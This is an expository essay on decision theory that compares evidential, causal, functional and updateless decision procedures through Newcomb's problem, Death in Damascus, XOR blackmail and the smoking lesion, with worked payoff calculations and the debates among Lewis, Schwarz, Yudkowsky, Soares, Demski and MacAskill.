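# Thought experiments as evidence for judging decision procedures

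## Decision procedures and the questions asked of them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. The agent may be a person, a firm or a machine. It holds beliefs with varying confidence, and it has goals that make some outcomes worth more to it than others. A decision procedure is a rule that takes those beliefs and goals and returns a choice. The term covers both the theories philosophers defend as accounts of rational choice and the designs an engineer might put into an artificial agent.

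The leading decision procedures give the same answer in most everyday decisions, so these are little help in choosing between procedures. Philosophers instead use cases, which are descriptions of situations, usually invented, where the procedures disagree. They work out what each procedure would have the agent do and compare that with a verdict, a judgment about what to choose in that situation that nobody has derived from a theory. When a procedure's answer conflicts with a verdict that people take to be correct, the case counts as a counterexample to the procedure. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, a choice involving two boxes of money that philosophers have argued over for more than fifty years.

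### Expected utility

Nearly every procedure in this literature builds on expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an act, one lists the outcomes it might have, multiplies the utility of each by its probability if the agent performs the act, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here *a* is the act, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, and Σ means "add these up". The agent picks the act with the highest total.

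Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, passing is worth 1 to her and failing is worth −8. If she doesn't, passing is worth 5 and failing is worth −2. She gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Studying scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

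She would be better off not having studied whether she passes (5 against 1) or fails (−2 against −8), but that is not a good reason to skip studying. Decision theorists say that one act *dominates* another when it is better in every state of the world, as not studying is here. Dominance is a reliable guide only when the states do not depend on the act, and studying changes how likely she is to pass.

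Passing can depend on studying in two senses: studying is evidence that the student will pass, and it also helps cause the student to pass. The "if" in the formula could refer to either relation. The student's case doesn't require a choice between them because they occur together, and a more unusual case is needed to separate them.

### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. The predictor put $1 million in the opaque box if she foresaw one-boxing and left it empty if she foresaw two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. The agent knows all of this and wants as much money as she can get.

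Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the "if" as a matter of evidence, and uses ordinary conditional probability:

EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

P(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* given that the agent performs act *a*. Informally, she chooses the act that would be the best news if she learned she had performed it. Let *p* be the predictor's accuracy, the same for both choices, and count a dollar as one unit of utility. If the agent one-boxes, the million is there with probability *p*, so one-boxing is worth p × 1,000,000. If she two-boxes, the million is there only if the predictor was wrong, so two-boxing is worth (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

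| Predictor's accuracy | One-boxing, by EDT | Two-boxing, by EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 51% | $510,000 | $491,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

If *r* is the small prize divided by the large one, here 0.001, one-boxing comes out ahead when p > (1 − p) + r. This rearranges to p > (1 + r)/2, so the break-even point is a surprisingly low 0.5005. The result goes back to *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979), and it means that the case needs only a forecaster slightly better than a coin, not a near-omniscient being. Lewis allowed that *r* might be somewhat larger for someone who values the first $1,000 more than the thousandth $1,000, but even if $1,000 is worth a hundredth as much as $1 million to the agent, the threshold is only 0.505.

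Lewis's *p* is the average of the chance of a correct forecast given that the agent one-boxes and the chance of a correct forecast given that she two-boxes. A predictor's overall track record does not determine either chance. If 90% of the people in a town one-box, a predictor who forecasts "one box" for everybody is right 90% of the time. Yet anyone who two-boxes is sure to get $1,001,000, and EDT favours two-boxing, because Lewis's average is (1 + 0)/2, just under the threshold. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, credit Isaac Levi with the underlying point that "right 90 percent of the time" is naturally a claim about how people act given the forecast, while the calculation needs the chance of the forecast given the act.

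Causal decision theory (CDT) treats the "if" as a matter of what the act brings about:

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

The *do* notation is Judea Pearl's. The agent takes her picture of the world, sets her act to *a* by hand, recomputes whatever lies causally downstream of the act, and leaves everything else as it was. The contents of the opaque box are not downstream of her choice. So let *q* be her probability that the million is there, whatever that happens to be. One-boxing is worth q × 1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Two-boxing wins by $1,000 for every value of *q*, and the predictor's accuracy drops out of the comparison altogether. Lewis, a two-boxer, held that taking the thousand is rational however reliable the prediction. Even a predictor who is certainly right changes nothing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision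 Theory*, since a one-boxer would still have done better by taking both. (Philosophers have several other ways of writing CDT. Lewis himself averaged over hypotheses about what does and does not depend causally on the agent's acts. For Newcomb's problem the versions agree.)

Schwarz's textbook gives an argument for two-boxing that uses no formulas. Suppose a friend helped to prepare the boxes, knows what is in the opaque one, and has agreed to signal which choice is better for you. She will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full. You know her advice before she gives it, so the argument works even if you have no such friend. One-boxers are not persuaded. They point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, and that the only goal was to get as much money as possible.

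### From a puzzle to a method

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the puzzle famous. He heard it in 1963 from the Princeton scientist Martin David Kruskal, a friend of both Nozick and Newcomb, a physicist in California. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick later called the cocktail party where he heard it the most consequential he had attended. He wrote about the puzzle in his dissertation and then in an article. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), Nozick asked the reader to imagine a being in whose predictions one has "enormous confidence", perhaps a visitor from a technically advanced planet, but he gave no accuracy figure. Later versions added the percentages and the transparent box.

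Schmidtz and Wright describe decision theory as it stood when Nozick wrote. Leonard Savage had assigned probabilities to states of the world without regard to what the agent does, so his theory could not account for the fact that studying raises the chance of passing. Four years before Nozick's article, Richard Jeffrey fixed this by letting the probability of a state vary with the act, which showed when an apparently dominant act is a mistake. Jeffrey's formula is now called EDT. Nozick found the opposite fault in Jeffrey's formula, which can give an act the highest expected utility because of a correlation that the act does nothing to produce.

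Nozick made the same point with other invented cases. In one, a man named Joe knows that his father is either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease, or Tom, who did not. The disease is associated with a genetic tendency towards academic life. Joe would like to be an academic, but he notices that choosing athletics would make it less likely that he is Stu's son and will fall ill. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on those grounds, because Joe can do nothing about who his father is.

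CDT did not exist as a separate theory in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to a 1972 letter in which Robert Stalnaker suggested to Lewis a new way of computing expected utility that would reconcile it with dominance in Newcomb's problem. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the suggestion in 1978 and drew the now standard distinction between causal and evidential theories. Newcomb's problem had exposed an ambiguity in the field's central formula, and a verdict on that problem had led philosophers to write a new formula. Philosophers looking for further improvements have since followed this example by inventing more cases with predictors.

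Lewis reports that some people dismissed Newcomb's problem by refusing to trust intuitions about "goofball cases". He answered that the prisoner's dilemma, which is common in life, has the same structure. In his version, two people in separate rooms are each offered $1,000, and each gets a million if and only if the *other* turns the thousand down. Each person's choice then roughly predicts the other's, provided that they think somewhat alike, and the threshold allows the likeness to be very slight. This answers the complaint that Newcomb's problem could never happen. It does less to show that anyone's verdict about the problem is reliable. Nozick found that almost everyone he asked thought the answer was obvious, but that they split almost evenly on what it was.

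### Functional and updateless choice

For a long time, the choice was between EDT and CDT. Two newer proposals, developed largely outside philosophy departments, change what the agent thinks she is choosing.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, start from the observation that a good predictor must have some model of how the agent reasons. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 when somebody enters 6288 + 1048, and neither causes the other to do so; they agree because they compute the same sum. An agent and an accurate model of her are related in the same way. Functional decision theory (FDT) therefore has the agent choose as if she were setting the output of her decision algorithm wherever anyone runs or predicts it:

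FDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) × U(o)

*F* is the agent's decision function and *x* is what she has observed. She performs the same surgery as in CDT, but on a fact about a computation instead of a fact about her body. In Newcomb's problem the prediction depends on that computation, so at 99% accuracy her expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, and she takes one box.

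Those are EDT's figures too, but Joe's choice of career shows how FDT differs from EDT. A correlation is enough to make an EDT agent avoid an academic career, at least on the simple reading of the theory. But a gene does not model anyone's reasoning, and Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an agent should treat a merely statistical link as unaffected by her decision. By that standard, Joe can become an academic, as he can under CDT.

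The formula is incomplete, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. What *F* returns for a given input is a mathematical fact. To evaluate an option she ends up rejecting, the agent has to suppose that *F* returns something else, which is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 has a different sum, and then work out what would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that she already knows which things depend on which computations, and they call the problem of how to determine these dependencies perhaps the largest one still open for the theory. In Newcomb's problem, the description of the case specifies the dependencies. In other cases, FDT's answer may be unclear in a way that CDT's is not.

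Updateless choice makes a separate change, to the information that the agent uses. Instead of weighing acts in the light of everything she now knows, she weighs whole policies, each of which assigns an act to every observation she might make, by the probabilities she had before observing anything:

Updateless: EU(π) = Σ P₀(o if π) × U(o)

Here π is a policy and P₀ is the earlier set of probabilities. She finds the best policy and does what it prescribes for her actual observation, even if that observation makes some other act look better.

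With an opaque box this adds nothing new. But suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If the agent sees that both are full, CDT and EDT now agree on taking both, because $1,001,000 is more than $1 million and no uncertainty remains. An updateless agent leaves the visible $1,000 behind, because she follows the policy with the highest expected value before she looked. With a 99% accurate predictor, a policy of leaving the thousand when the boxes are full, and taking it when the large one is empty, is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. A policy of always taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000.

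The two proposals do not fit together neatly. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, and in their formula an observation only selects which output the agent sets, so their agent leaves the thousand as well. But the participants in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021) did not agree on whether FDT has to be updateless. Rob Bensinger posted this conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where FDT was developed, and staff of the funder Open Philanthropy. In it, Scott Garrabrant suggested three independent choices: whether the agent identifies with her algorithm or with her body, whether she reasons by causation or by evidence, and whether she updates. On this view, the "if" in the updateless formula can be read causally or evidentially.

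### Three questions about one case

Someone who asks what Newcomb's problem shows about these procedures could be asking which act is rational for the agent facing the boxes, which procedure one should build into an agent that may someday face them, or which procedure capable agents will in fact follow.

Academic philosophers have mostly wanted to know which act is rational. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 collection of essays on the case, Spencer contrasts the orthodox view that rationality applies primarily to choices with a rival view that it applies primarily to the dispositions behind them. On the orthodox view, the agent's circumstances are given. If the box is empty because she is the sort of person who two-boxes, she can no longer change that. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, therefore answered the taunt that one-boxers end up richer by saying that two-boxers never had a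 choice about whether to have a million.

Suppose an engineer who fully accepts CDT has to write the program for a machine that will face the boxes next week. The predictor will study the finished program tomorrow and fill the opaque box accordingly, so the engineer's choice comes before the prediction and helps to cause it. Under CDT, a one-boxing program is therefore worth p × 1,000,000 to her, and a two-boxing program is worth (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000. These formulas and the resulting threshold are the same as in the EDT calculation, but the probabilities now reflect the effects of her choice. At 99% accuracy, CDT favours the one-boxing program by $979,000.

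When the machine takes only one box, the engineer can consistently say that it chose irrationally and that she was right to build it. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a causal decision theorist may think it rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but irrational to one-box. The engineer's two judgments differ because she wrote the program before the predictor filled the box. If the predictor had filled the box first, CDT would favour the two-boxing program. More generally, Yudkowsky and Soares note, as earlier writers had, that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself would stop using CDT for future dilemmas but keep it for any Newcomb-like problem already under way.

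They count this against CDT. They argue that a correct theory of rational choice should endorse its own use, so a theory that advises its followers to abandon it as soon as possible is a poor candidate. Some causal decision theorists accept the consequence and don't consider it a problem. MacAskill makes a different objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. If the defenders of FDT are asking which procedure is best to follow, they have not offered a rival to CDT and EDT, which philosophers propose as standards for judging acts. Much of the disagreement between the camps is about how the best procedure relates to the rational act. Anyone who thinks that a rational act just *is* what the best procedure returns will think the engineer's two remarks about her machine contradict each other.

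The design question also depends on information that the case does not contain, including how often the agent will meet predictors, how good they will be, and what they will reward. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that an engineer would be unwise to build an FDT agent for a world where someone had set out to punish FDT agents. He adds that an engineer can also adjust what the agent cares about. In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a selfish agent, CDT leads both to confess, and both do badly. If each copy instead cares about the other's sentence as much as its own, CDT leads both to stay silent. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. It would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but this does not trouble him because that situation practically never comes up.

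Whether the case stays so rare depends on the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares note that computer programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict, and that programmers routinely act on predictions of what their systems will do. A far-fetched case may therefore deserve more of a designer's attention when the agent is software. But how often the case arises has no bearing on which act is rational for an agent facing the boxes.

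How capable agents will actually behave is an empirical question, and neither a verdict about rationality nor an engineer's preference settles it. Schwarz considers one process that produces agents, natural selection, and asks whether we should expect it to have favoured people who refuse blackmail and cooperate with those like themselves. He thinks it might have, but by giving them pride and fellow feeling rather than by changing their decision procedure.

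Agents that learn from experience complicate this further, as Abram Demski argued in the 2021 exchange. Suppose an EDT agent faces Newcomb's problem many times. If the predictor knows what the agent will do no better than the agent itself does, the act reveals nothing about the box that the agent didn't already know, so the correlation disappears and the agent learns to two-box, as CDT recommends. If the predictor knows better than the agent, the correlation survives and the agent learns to one-box. A CDT agent that learns about causes by experimenting may also learn to one-box in that case, because no experiment it can run will show that its choice doesn't determine what is in the box. Demski flagged the assumptions behind that last step as contentious, and he reached his conclusions by reasoning rather than by testing real systems. If he is right, EDT and CDT agents could behave alike in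 Newcomb's problem, and an observer who saw an agent one-box could not tell from that which formula it was using.

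## Building a dilemma and computing the answers

Philosophers who build a case in which two decision procedures choose differently have to specify what each outcome is worth to the agent, what she knows when she chooses, and why her act is correlated with something it does not cause. They need this correlation because, as Yudkowsky and Soares show, EDT, CDT and FDT agree whenever everything correlated with the act is an effect of the act. The correlation comes from a predictor in Newcomb's problem and from a gene in other cases. Philosophers then have to choose payoffs for which an agent who takes the correlation into account chooses differently from one who ignores it.

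The agent's knowledge includes how sure she is of her own choice. If she is already certain that she will one-box, her probability of finding the million given that she two-boxes is undefined, so EDT can compute an expected utility only for one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that such an agent has to one-box, but Schwarz replies that he sees no reason to rank an undefined value below a defined one. The question does not arise in most cases, because the agent is assumed to be undecided.

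### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper devised a case in which an agent tries to avoid Death. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) uses a slightly asymmetric version. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death picked a city yesterday by predicting where she would be. His predictions are never wrong, and he cannot change his plan now. If they are in the same city tomorrow, she dies. Otherwise she lives, which is worth $1,000 to her.

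| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | $0 | $1,000 |
| She flees | $999 | −$1 |

Since Death is never wrong, an EDT agent expects $0 if she stays and −$1 if she flees, so she stays. An FDT agent calculates the same values, because she treats Death's prediction as depending on her algorithm.

Under CDT, nothing she does now affects where Death is. If *q* is her probability that he is in Damascus, staying is worth 1,000 × (1 − q) and fleeing is worth 1,000 × q − 1. The two are equal when *q* is 0.5005. But she knows that Death predicted correctly, so *q* is also her probability that she will stay. If she is 90% sure of staying, fleeing looks much better, at $899 against $100. If she becomes sure of fleeing, staying looks better. So CDT's answer depends on what she expects to do, and causal decision theorists disagree about what she should do.

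This makes the case a poor test of CDT. Levinstein and Soares therefore turn to a variant from the philosopher Arif Ahmed (2014), in which a stranger offers to sell the agent a coin for $1. Fleeing is now free. The coin is truly random, so Death can foresee whether she will buy it but not how it will land. If she doesn't buy it, he foresees perfectly where she will go. (Without that last condition she could get the benefit of the coin for nothing, by tossing one of her own.)

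Wherever Death is, the coin gives her an even chance of being somewhere else, so buying it is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = $499 under all three procedures. The procedures differ in the values they give her options without the coin. Under EDT and FDT, she would certainly die without it, so staying and fleeing are both worth $0 and she should buy. Under CDT, staying is worth 1,000 × (1 − *q*) and fleeing is worth 1,000 × *q*. These add up to $1,000, so at least one of them is worth $500 or more. Under CDT, she therefore should not buy the coin, because staying or fleeing is worth at least a dollar more, whatever *q* is. Levinstein and Soares think it clear that she should buy.

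They limit this result to the versions of CDT they have discussed, and add another case to cover the other versions. The agent can go to either city for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies on the mountain, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. Dying there nets her $500, and surviving there leaves her $1 down. Wherever Death has gone, she would do better in either city than on the mountain, so climbing is dominated and no standard version of CDT permits it. EDT and FDT agents know that Death will be wherever they go, so they climb, because they would get $500 on the mountain and $0 in a city.

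### XOR blackmail

A case aimed at EDT needs a correlation that the agent would be foolish to act on. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, credit Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein (2015) with one such case, called XOR blackmail. In programming, "XOR" means "exactly one of these two".

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay if she received a letter asking for $1,000. She then receives the letter, which explains that the predictor sent it because either the house has no termites and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will not pay.

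| After the letter arrives | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | −$1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
| She refuses | −$1,000,000 | $0 |

If the letter is true and she pays, there are no termites and she loses $1,000. If it is true and she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. An EDT agent therefore pays. A CDT agent refuses, because the termites are either there or not, and refusing saves her $1,000 in both cases. An FDT agent also refuses. The predictor has modelled her, so her algorithm affects whether she gets the letter, but not whether she has termites.

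Suppose that one house in a hundred has termites and the predictor investigates 10,000 homeowners who would pay. The 100 with termites get no letter, and the other 9,900 get one and pay $1,000 each. Among 10,000 homeowners who would refuse, only the 100 with termites get the letter. Paying changes who gets the letter, but termites are equally common in both groups. The payers lose an average of $10,990 each and the refusers lose an average of $10,000, and the $990 difference comes from the payments.

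EDT goes wrong here only because the agent chooses after reading the letter. Before the letter arrives, a plan to pay is no evidence about the state of the house, so an updateless EDT agent would plan to refuse and would then refuse. Abram Demski makes this point in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. He had long considered XOR blackmail the main effective argument for preferring CDT to EDT, but he thinks agents should be updateless anyway, and updateless EDT gets the case right.

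### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The best-known case against EDT is older and involves no predictor. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer, but an arterial lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of people with the lesion get a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. She cannot check whether she has the lesion.

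Under CDT she should smoke, because smoking gains her $1,000 and does not change her risk of cancer. EDT's answer also depends on how common the lesion is among smokers and non-smokers, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not specify. Suppose 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have it. A smoker's chance of cancer is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 79.4%, and a non-smoker's is 20.6%. Smoking is worth 0.206 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $207,000 and refraining is worth $794,000, so under EDT she should give up a harmless pleasure. With these payoffs, EDT favours refraining as soon as the lesion is about a tenth of a percentage point more common among smokers.

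The philosopher Ellery Eells replied in the early 1980s with what is now called the tickle defence. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving, and the agent can feel whether she has one. Suppose that half of the population has the craving. Of those who do, 95% have the lesion and five in six smoke. Of those who don't, 5% have the lesion and one in six smokes. Suppose also that smokers and non-smokers with the craving are equally likely to have the lesion, as are smokers and non-smokers without the craving. These figures produce the 80% and 20% above. But once the agent knows whether she has the craving, she learns nothing more about the lesion from whether she smokes.

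| What the agent knows about herself | Smoking, by EDT | Refraining, by EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $207,000 | $794,000 |
| She has the craving | $60,000 | $59,000 |
| She does not have the craving | $942,000 | $941,000 |

The craving is strong evidence that she has the lesion, but she has that evidence whether or not she smokes. An EDT agent who knows her own cravings therefore smokes, as a CDT agent does, and the case is no longer a counterexample to EDT. The lesion, the cancer and the payoffs are unchanged, and the only difference is what the agent knows about herself, which the usual description doesn't specify. A case can count against a procedure only if its description determines what the procedure recommends, and the usual description doesn't determine what EDT recommends.

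The defence creates a problem for anyone who favours EDT for recommending one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same reasoning can produce a version of EDT that two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the agent can feel the inclination that the predictor relied on, she may learn nothing further about the box from her choice.

The defence also depends on assumptions that one can reject, which Schwarz examines in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a post on Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. One assumption is that the lesion works through desire. Bas van Fraassen suggested that it might instead affect whether people who intend to smoke actually do so. Ahmed answers, and Schwarz agrees, that the agent is then choosing whether to *try* to smoke, and that trying is not evidence of the lesion.

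Schwarz is more doubtful about the assumption that the agent knows her own desires. EDT tells her to choose the act with the highest expected utility given her beliefs and desires, and she could do that reliably without being able to report them. He therefore proposes a more detailed case. A gene causes cancer and, separately, a desire to smoke so overwhelming that people with the gene would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither, and they all smoke. The agent does not have the gene but doesn't know this, and she has only a slight preference for smoking. If she refrains, she can be confident that she doesn't have the gene, so EDT tells her to refrain. The story looks coherent to Schwarz, though he is not fully convinced.

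### Would an ideal reasoner see any difference?

Demski makes a different objection, that the smoking lesion is ill-posed. The case assumes that people with the lesion smoke more than others. But if everyone is an EDT agent who knows the facts of the case, they all refrain, with or without the lesion, and the correlation that made them refrain disappears. Figures for the general population would matter only if the agent chose the way that population does.

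*Smoking Lesion Steelman* tries to repair the smoking lesion case with robots. Half of them, the smoke-lovers, value smoking at +10, and the rest value it at −1 because of the expense. A hunter destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and every robot values being destroyed at −100. The robots use their values to calculate what to do, but the part of each robot that holds its beliefs has no access to those values, so a robot can learn what it likes only from what it does. Each robot also occasionally acts at random.

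The smoke-lovers can't all refrain apart from these accidents, because smoking would then be no sign of being a smoke-lover and they would have no reason to refrain. They can't all smoke either, because smoking would then be nearly certain proof that the hunter was coming. They end up smoking about one and a half times as often as the others do by accident. At that rate, a robot that smokes has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, and one that refrains has about a 50% chance. The extra ten percentage points of risk lower expected utility by 10, which exactly cancels the pleasure. So smoke-lovers that follow EDT nearly always pass up a +10 with no downside, while CDT smoke-lovers take it. Being updateless does not help the EDT smoke-lovers, because the problem remains from every earlier point of view.

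Demski concedes that this is a bad way to build an agent. A commenter on his post argued that the same kind of ignorance can also be used to argue against CDT. In this version, a smoke-lover gets +10 from smoking if the hunter is going to destroy it and −90 if not, and refraining is worth 0. A CDT smoke-lover that thinks it has a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and refrains. An EDT smoke-lover notices that only smoke-lovers would smoke, values smoking at about +10 and smokes. Another commenter thought that CDT was right to refrain, given what the robot knew. It is therefore hard to tell whether Demski's example shows a fault in EDT or only the trouble with not knowing one's own values.

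By the 2021 *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski was saying that EDT and CDT do the same thing in the smoking lesion, and that cases where they differ are harder to find than people realise, though he warned that this was not the standard view. Scott Garrabrant replied that the ordinary versions of the two aren't hard to separate, and gave XOR blackmail as an example. He thought that to separate the updateless versions, one would have to "cheat" by giving the agent some strange way of forming beliefs, because the tickle defence protects a reasoner who updates correctly on everything. But he added that all agents have strange ways of forming beliefs, so the question of whether the updateless versions differ remains.

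Demski and Schwarz disagree less about the smoking lesion than this suggests. Demski finds it plausible that EDT and CDT would give the same answer for an ideal agent, who can take account of everything that feeds into her decision. Schwarz would not grant that a rational agent has to be ideal in that sense, since he sees no reason why she must know all her desires. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how much self-knowledge the word "ideal" should imply, which recalculating the case can't settle.

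Others have become unsure of the case too. In *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, a forum user withdrew the smoking lesion as an example against EDT, and a commenter remarked that people do not agree on what the scenario is. Another user, in *Is EDT correct?*, tried to replace the lesion with a law of physics that affects both whether agents chew gum and how many planets there are. The attempt failed for the same reason, since an agent who already knows how she thinks learns nothing about planets from chewing gum.

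Isaacs and Levinstein built a case to which the tickle defence doesn't apply. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. First he goes through two rounds in a cell, and they erase his memory after each decision. In each round a light flashes red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and otherwise it flashes green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later flash is red. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees red but doesn't know which round it is.

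If John is someone who doesn't pay, the chance of torture is 90%. If he is someone who pays, red lights are more common in the second round whichever way the coin landed, so a red light is weaker evidence of tails. Isaacs and Levinstein put the chance of torture at 86.7% if he pays, in a variant designed to avoid a dispute about how to reason when one is unsure of the time. An EDT agent pays to get that drop of about three percentage points, although paying doesn't affect the coin. Introspection doesn't help John, because the correlation is between his actual choices in the two rounds and doesn't depend on any craving he could notice. Isaacs and Levinstein are arguing against EDT without the requirement that an act be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent is sure of performing it. They allow that EDT with this requirement would probably give a different answer.

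### When do two systems run the same algorithm?

FDT's answers in these cases relied on the claim that Death's prediction depends on the agent's algorithm and the termites do not. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about what depends on an algorithm, which leaves FDT "deeply indeterminate".

Part of his argument is about how predictors work. Suppose that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and the predictor looks only at the agent's nationality. The predictor isn't running the agent's algorithm or anything like it, so on the most natural reading FDT treats the correlation as merely statistical and recommends two-boxing. Levinstein and Soares accept this for a predictor who goes by eye colour. They also discuss a case where Death looks up the agent's location in an appointment book, and there they hold that the entry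 depends on the agent's algorithm, on the grounds that the book is a reliable guide to what the agent will decide. But eye colour can be a reliable guide too, and they have no general theory that distinguishes such cases.

FDT's answer in Newcomb's problem therefore depends on how the predictor makes its predictions, as well as on how reliable it is, while CDT's answer is the same whatever the method. Demski suggested to MacAskill that defenders of FDT could accept two-boxing when the predictor bases its prediction on nationality. MacAskill thinks this gives up much of the theory's appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

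He also describes a gradual series of cases. At one end, a gene causes people to one-box and, by a separate physical process, puts money in the box. Further along, somebody reads the gene and puts the money there. The reader could be barely aware of what he is doing or understand it fully. FDT has to switch from two-boxing to one-boxing somewhere in the series, but no point looks like the right place for so large a change.

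MacAskill's more radical argument compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then gives its negative. If the sign marks positive numbers in the foreign country, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill holds that no fact about the machines determines which description is correct. The same would be true of an agent and a simulation of her, so what FDT recommends would remain unsettled even if the predictor simulates the agent.

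This seems less damaging than the examples with nationality and eye colour. The predictor fills the box after one output of the simulation and leaves it empty after another, which gives the outputs a meaning, at least in this case. That doesn't help when the predictor's model is only roughly like the agent. FDT then needs an account of when two different algorithms are similar enough, as Levinstein and Soares acknowledge, and nobody has one.

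Schwarz raises a further difficulty with the mathematically false suppositions that FDT requires. In mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. If FDT's suppositions worked that way, supposing that the algorithm returns "two-box" would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it holds a million. It is also unclear whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different answer to this problem should hold fixed its answers to other problems. If not, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of some other act in some other situation.

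Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical gap. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from an unproved conjecture, even though either the conjecture or its denial is impossible, and an FDT agent only needs to handle narrow questions about how a prediction would change. But FDT has no method for identifying its wider kind of dependence, whereas Pearl explained how to infer causes from observation and experiment. Anyone who applies FDT to a dilemma therefore has to specify the dependencies by hand, and two people who specify different ones will get different answers. This hardly matters with exact copies, because everyone would specify the same dependencies.

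Demski replied to MacAskill's critique that FDT is vague partly on purpose, and that other procedures have similar problems. EDT, for example, runs into trouble when the agent is a program that can prove what it will do. He also proposed that anyone who states a decision problem should specify clearly how agents get into it. Under this rule, a description of the smoking lesion would have to explain how agents who reason by EDT come to smoke more often when they have the lesion. Demski's robots and Schwarz's overwhelming desire are both attempts at such an explanation, and in both the agent does not know what she wants.

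## From a verdict to a conclusion about a procedure

In XOR blackmail, an EDT agent pays $1,000 to a blackmailer although paying does nothing about the termites. Levinstein and Soares conclude in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that cases like this show EDT to be "fatally flawed". Written out, the inference has three premises:

1. EDT recommends that the homeowner pay.
2. She ought not to pay.
3. A correct decision procedure never recommends an act that the agent ought not to choose.

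So EDT is not a correct decision procedure. Because the argument is valid, anyone who wants to keep EDT has to reject a premise. They can dispute the calculation, the verdict, or the requirement that a procedure be right in every case.

### Disputing the calculation

Defenders of EDT use the tickle defence to dispute a calculation, and defenders of CDT have similar replies. In Death in Damascus, fleeing looks much better to an agent who is 90% sure of staying. As Levinstein and Soares explain, the philosopher James Joyce thinks it is premature to conclude from this that CDT tells her to flee. She knows that she tends to do whatever looks best, so seeing that fleeing looks best should make her more confident that she will flee, and so more confident that Death is in Aleppo. If this lowers her confidence in staying to 70%, fleeing is now worth $699 and staying $300, and she has to adjust again.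 She can stop at 50.05%, where both are worth $499.50.

Joyce holds that she may then do either. Frank Arntzenius holds that CDT then determines only what she should believe, not what she should do. A critic who gave "flee" as CDT's answer would be attacking a calculation that neither Joyce nor Arntzenius accepts. CDT's answer about Ahmed's coin doesn't depend on her confidence.

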